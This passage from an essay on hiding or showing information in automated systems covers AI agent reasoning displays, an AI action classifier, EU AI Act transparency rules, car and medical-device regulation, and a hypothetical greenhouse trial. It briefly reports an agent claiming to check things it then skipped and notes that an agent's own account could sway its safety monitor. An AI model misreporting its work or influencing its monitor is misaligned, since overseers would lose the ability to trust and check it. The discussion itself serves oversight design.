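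Seeing a model's reasoning can still help users correct it. In the discussion of Claude Code's display, one developer said the model often wrote that it needed to look at several things and then failed to do so. The developer used to interrupt and send it back, but could not do this once the display hid the reasoning. Another said that seeing the reasoning made it possible to tell sooner when the model had made a wrong assumption. These are individual accounts, and neither developer measured how often interrupting helped. The interruptions also depended on comparing the reasoning with what the agent did, so showing the reasoning but hiding the actions would have been much less useful.

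Anthropic found some evidence for showing less while designing auto mode. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. When the engineers included both, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went too far. They thought a shorter record was easier to read and made it harder for the agent to influence the decision with its own account of events.

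That test involved an AI reviewer and changed two things at once, so it does not show how explanations affect people. But its result is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which people trusted an aid more after seeing its reasoning but did not catch more of its mistakes.

For most users, the agent's assumptions are more useful than a long account of its reasoning. Before deleting anything, the agent in Anthropic's example could have shown "Assuming 'old branches' includes the 14 on the shared server". A user who meant only the branches on their own computer would see the mistake immediately. The full reasoning, or as much of it as the company is willing to release, can stay in the log for anyone who investigates later.

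## Checking a decision to hide against the law and against real users

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves whether to tell users about a model switch or a weakened answer, and they changed course when users objected. Makers of cars and medical software have less freedom, because regulators expect them to show certain information. But the rules set only a minimum and mostly leave the wording, timing and amount of detail to the maker. A company can follow all of them and still have a display that leads people to interfere with working automation, so it also needs to test the display with users.

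### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. It places others on deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. If a recruitment agency buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

The Act classifies ranking applicants as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions given to deployers of a high-risk system must cover, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or cause harm, and how people can oversee it. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Instructions can't be both very concise and very complete, so the provider has to judge what to leave out. Article 13 requires an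 "appropriate type and degree" of transparency but no particular on-screen message.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand what it can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A provider would therefore find it hard to defend hiding a function as Boeing hid MCAS. But the provider has to do this only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room to simplify. For example, a recruiter needs to know that the software misreads scanned CVs but doesn't need to know which server ranked them.

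Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider might try to comply by adding a sentence to the manual that tells recruiters to think for themselves. Even an instructional video did not noticeably reduce crashes in the antilock-brake tests, so a sentence in a manual probably won't achieve much.

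Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave companies more time to prepare for the high-risk rules, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, the date is 2 August 2028.

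Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and it covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems. Providers must design any AI system that deals directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Older systems had a grace period until 2 December 2026, but only for adding machine-readable marks to the content they generate.

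The European Commission's guidelines (2026) limit the exception for obvious cases to situations where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI system. A coding assistant available only to professional developers can qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies could pass for a person's does not. The provider can't disclose this only in the terms and conditions, or rely on a vague word such as "assistant".

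Within those limits, the provider can choose a written label, a spoken sentence or another format. The Commission expects one prominent notice before the first interaction to be enough in most cases, and it warns that people stop noticing a message they see too often ("banner blindness"). But it wants reminders in riskier settings, for example when the user is a child or in distress.

Article 50's basic requirement is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, which is a much smaller duty than telling them what the machine is doing. A chatbot that introduces itself as AI and then silently switches to a weaker model still meets that requirement. The European Commission says agents should also disclose whom they are acting for and identify themselves to the person instructing them at key steps, such as when they need authorisation or rely on another AI system's output. But these duties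 don't cover what agents write to each other, so they would not have stopped OpenAI from encrypting the instructions in Codex.

### What drivers must see

The rules for driver assistance are much more specific. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer a car and control its speed for long periods while the driver remains responsible. According to the original text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver must know whether the system is active or on stand-by, what manoeuvre it is performing or proposing, and whether they need to act. The system must also report failures that affect it and warn when it detects that it is reaching the limits of the conditions it can handle.

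The regulation also allows a fair amount of hiding and delay:

| Situation | What the driver must get | What the maker can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The system has failed | A visual signal | The signal while the system is off, until the driver tries to switch it on |
| The driver lets go of the wheel | A request to hold it after 5 seconds | The request for up to 5 more seconds, if the driver is watching the road |
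| The driver stays inattentive | Increasingly strong warnings | Individual warnings while another is active |
| The speed limit changes | A sound or vibration | Nothing by default, but the driver can turn the signal off permanently |

Makers also have a legal reason to keep messages short. The regulation does not count the instrument panel as something the driver needs to watch. So if a driver spends five seconds reading a message there at ordinary speeds, the car must warn them to look at the road.

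The manufacturer must list and explain every message for the authority that approves the car. For each type of failure, it must state the warning given "to the driver and/or to service/technical inspection personnel". This wording seems to let the manufacturer report some faults only to a mechanic, provided they don't affect the assistance the driver is using.

The authority must then simulate the failure of at least one component and check what the driver would see. This could reveal a problem like the burst of alerts on the Lion Air flight, if the testers look at the whole dashboard. But the regulation bars the authority from testing several failures at once, so the approval doesn't show how a driver would cope if a camera and a radar failed together. The manufacturer would have to test that itself.

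Later amendments let the car do more by itself, which makes advance notice more important. One, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), allows the system to start manoeuvres by itself and skip some requests to hold the wheel. When a UN working group discussed a further set, Norway's representative objected that such features might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The UN adopted that set in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Under the original text, the car should give at least three seconds' notice, where possible, of a manoeuvre that it starts. Three seconds is long enough for a driver to read "Changing lane", but probably not to read a reason, look in the mirror and decide whether to object.

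### What doctors must be able to review

In the United States, whether some medical software is regulated as a device depends partly on what it shows doctors. A 2016 law excludes certain software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says the fourth is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

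According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends disclosing the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs, and a plain-language account of how its makers developed and validated the algorithm. Makers can put this information in the software or in its labelling, so some of it can stay off the screen. Hardian Health says the 2026 guidance is also more explicit than the previous version in permitting software to give a single recommendation.

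A company can still try to sell software that hides the basis of its recommendations, but the rule makes this more expensive. The software loses the exemption, and the FDA regulates it as what Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls "device" software.

In an emergency, even a good explanation may not be enough. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, though it hasn't made clear which decisions are time-critical. The position is realistic, because a doctor with 30 seconds to act can't check how an algorithm was validated.

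The fourth criterion depends on doctors using the information to question the software. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, extra detail did not help people catch an aid's mistakes. The FDA's list may work better because it includes the algorithm's inputs, and information about inputs helped people adjust demand forecasts. A company would still need to check whether it also helps doctors using its own product.

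### Testing three versions of a message

None of these provisions sets a minimum share of users who must respond correctly to a message. The company has to choose that minimum and design a trial to test whether the message meets it.

The maker of the greenhouse controller could compare three displays in a simulated greenhouse: the original "Unusual temperature", no message, and the reworded "Check the thermometer…". Each grower would use one display. When the odd reading appeared, the controller would be running the vents properly for half of the growers and would have failed for the other half. The maker should assign growers at random to the six resulting groups.

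Each grower should see only one display and one odd reading. A grower who has just read the reworded message will understand the vague one better, and a grower who has just dealt with a failure will be watching for another.

The growers also shouldn't know what the trial is about. They should get the manual that a buyer would get, and the maker can say that it is studying how people run a greenhouse and explain the rest afterwards. NHTSA did much the same in its antilock-brake tests. The growers need other work, such as potting seedlings, and the abnormal reading should come after a long uneventful stretch. Otherwise they will stare at the display, and almost any message will seem to work.

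The maker's own engineers are the wrong people to test because they know what the controller is doing. The trial should include new customers, people who dislike gadgets and people who depend on a screen reader. Participants should also have a range of incomes, because income made a large difference in the antilock-brake survey.

Before the first run, the maker has to define what counts as a harmful override. A simulator helps, because the maker can replay the same afternoon without the grower's action. If the plants do better in the replay, the override was harmful. The maker also needs a deadline for the grower to take over after a failure. If plants start to suffer 45 minutes after the vents wrongly close on a hot day, and the greenhouse takes 10 minutes to cool, a grower who has not taken over within 35 minutes has missed the failure.

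The results might look like this, with 60 growers in each of the six groups:

| Display | Harmful overrides when the controller worked | Correct overrides when it failed | Missed failures | Median time to a correct override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 3 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 31 minutes |
| "Unusual temperature" | 21 of 60 | 42 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 4 minutes |
| "Check the thermometer…" | 6 of 60 | 42 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 9 minutes |

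These invented numbers are the inputs to the net-benefit formula. Compared with no message, both wordings raise the rate of correct overrides by 60 percentage points. The original wording also raises the rate of harmful overrides by 30 points, while the new wording raises it by only 5. The new wording adds a five-minute delay while growers walk to the thermometer, which is acceptable here but would not be in a car.

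With groups of 60, the estimates are still rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 60 points runs from about 46 to 74, and for the 5 points from about −4 to 14. The maker can put the less favourable end of each range into the formula, keeping the earlier values for everything else:

**0.10 × 0.46 × 100 − 0.90 × 0.14 × 20 − 1 ≈ +1.1**

The reworded message is still better than no message, so the maker doesn't need a larger trial to choose between them. It would need one if the reworded message had not been better.

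The 0.10 chance that the controller is wrong when the message appears has to come from service records, because the maker caused the controller to fail in half of the trial runs. The trial also can't show what growers will do after seeing the message 50 times. To find out, the maker could invite some of them back for several weeks and analyse those later runs separately.

Average response times can mislead because the slowest users are the most likely to be harmed, and Boeing's four-second assumption about MAX pilots misled in this way. The greenhouse maker should report the slowest responses and count people who never responded instead of dropping them from the average. It should also ask all the growers what they thought was happening, because some who left a working controller alone may not have seen the message and would have done the same with a broken one.

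### What 59 users can and cannot show

Suppose the maker improves the wording again and runs a new trial with a working controller, in which nobody takes over. If the true rate of harmful overrides is r, the chance that n independent users all avoid one is

**(1 − r)ⁿ**

If a display caused harmful overrides for 5% of users, the chance of seeing none in a trial of 59 users would be 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, slightly less than one in 20. A trial of 59 users with no harmful overrides therefore supports a true rate below 5%, at 95% confidence. With 58 users, the chance would be just over one in 20, so the trial would fall just short of that confidence level.

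The users have to be independent. Ten growers who do six runs each provide 60 runs, but a grower who misunderstands the message may do so in all six. The maker also has to fix the number of users in advance. If one of the 59 growers takes over wrongly, the upper limit on the rate of wrong takeovers rises to about 8%. To allow for one such mistake and still support a rate below 5%, the maker needs to plan for 93 users from the start.

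Much lower rates need far more people:

| Rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Users needed, with no harmful override |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 |

A rate below 5% can still mean a lot of harm. If 20,000 greenhouses show the message once a month, it appears 240,000 times a year. At a rate of 4%, growers would make 9,600 harmful overrides. Most might only wilt a few lettuces. But suppose that one in every 1,000 times the message appears, the grower destroys the whole crop, for example by shutting the vents at noon and going home. That would happen about 240 times a year, yet there is a 94% chance that it wouldn't happen at all in a trial with 59 users.

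To find such cases, the maker would do better to ask what is the worst thing a grower could do after each message than to recruit more volunteers. Even 300,000 volunteers would show only how people behave in the situations the maker thought to simulate. The maker can then make the harmful action harder to do or easier to reverse. For example, the controller could reopen the vents at 40°C unless the grower holds down a button on the unit. The changes to MCAS after the crashes worked similarly.

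### Recording what is hidden

Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to list the messages that drivers get. A designer who hides messages also needs a list of the hidden ones, so that someone remembers to reconsider them. A written record that named the version of MCAS it covered might have prompted someone to ask the FAA again after the redesign.

Suppose the greenhouse maker keeps the reworded message but finds that many odd readings disappear within a few minutes, usually because sunlight has crossed the sensor. It decides to hold the message back for ten minutes. Its record could look like this:

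| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is hidden? | Odd temperature readings that clear within 10 minutes |
| From whom? | Growers, on the main display |
| Why? | The controller was wrong in 20 of 2,000 such cases. The message is worth showing only above about 3.3%, and frequent false messages would teach growers to ignore it |
| Who still sees it? | Service engineers, who get every reading with its time and duration |
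| How can a user find it? | Under "Recent readings", one press from the main display. The manual explains the delay on its first page |
| What would reverse the decision? | One crop loss within a day of a hidden reading, or a controller that is wrong in more than 3% of cases over three months |
| Which version does it cover? | Vent software 4.2. The decision lapses with any change to the sensors or vent control |

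The designer can check the ten-minute hold against the rule for holding back alerts. Plants start to suffer after 45 minutes, and the greenhouse takes 10 minutes to cool. If the slowest grower in the trial took 20 minutes to respond, the longest safe hold is 15 minutes. The margin is small, so shortening the hold during a heatwave would be sensible.

The entry under "Why?" should name the harmful override the designer expects and the evidence for it. "Users might worry" is too vague to check. If the real reason is commercial, as it seems to have been at least partly for MCAS, the record should also say so, so a reviewer can ask who saves money and who takes the risk.

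Before the product goes on sale, the designer should write down the conditions for reversing the decision to hide the message. Once a company has shipped 20,000 controllers, it has a strong incentive to decide that the latest fault is not serious enough to meet them. For the same reason, someone other than the person who chose to hide the message should check the figures.

### Signs that hiding is failing

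Some problems appear only after months of use. The maker can look for them in service records, support calls and what customers do to the product:

- **Workarounds.** Growers hang their own thermometers next to the sensor or wedge the vents open. The free tool that restored Claude Code's file names was a workaround too.
- **Unexplained disengagements.** Growers switch to manual although the display shows nothing wrong. If this happens in 1% of ordinary hours but in 4% of the hours after a hidden reading, they are probably noticing something and reacting to it without an explanation.
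- **Wrong theories.** Customers report normal behaviour as a fault, or think the company has a secret motive, as some ChatGPT users did.
- **Repairs that find nothing.** Engineers replace parts that later pass every test, and the fault comes back. They may be missing information that the product has but does not pass on, as happened with the AirAsia aircraft.
- **Heavy use of the hidden page.** If a third of growers open "Recent readings" every morning, the readings probably belong on the main display.

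None of these is proof. People also switch to manual because of a storm, and some growers simply like having thermometers. So the maker needs a comparison, such as the ordinary hours in the second example, as well as a count.

To find out whether their messages to drivers cause or prevent harmful overrides, carmakers may have to collect more data than the law requires. Regulation 171 requires them to report at least once a year how often the system switched itself off, and whether the cause was a failure, a limit of the system or something else. The required figures do not include how often drivers overrode the system.

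A lack of complaints is weak evidence that hiding works, as the misdialled telephone calls of the 1960s showed. Where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, the maker can get better evidence by continuing to show the message on a random 5% of its products. If greenhouse growers who see every odd reading lose fewer plants than the rest, the maker should restore the message for everyone. With 20,000 greenhouses, the comparison group would have 1,000, enough to detect a common problem but not a rare catastrophe.
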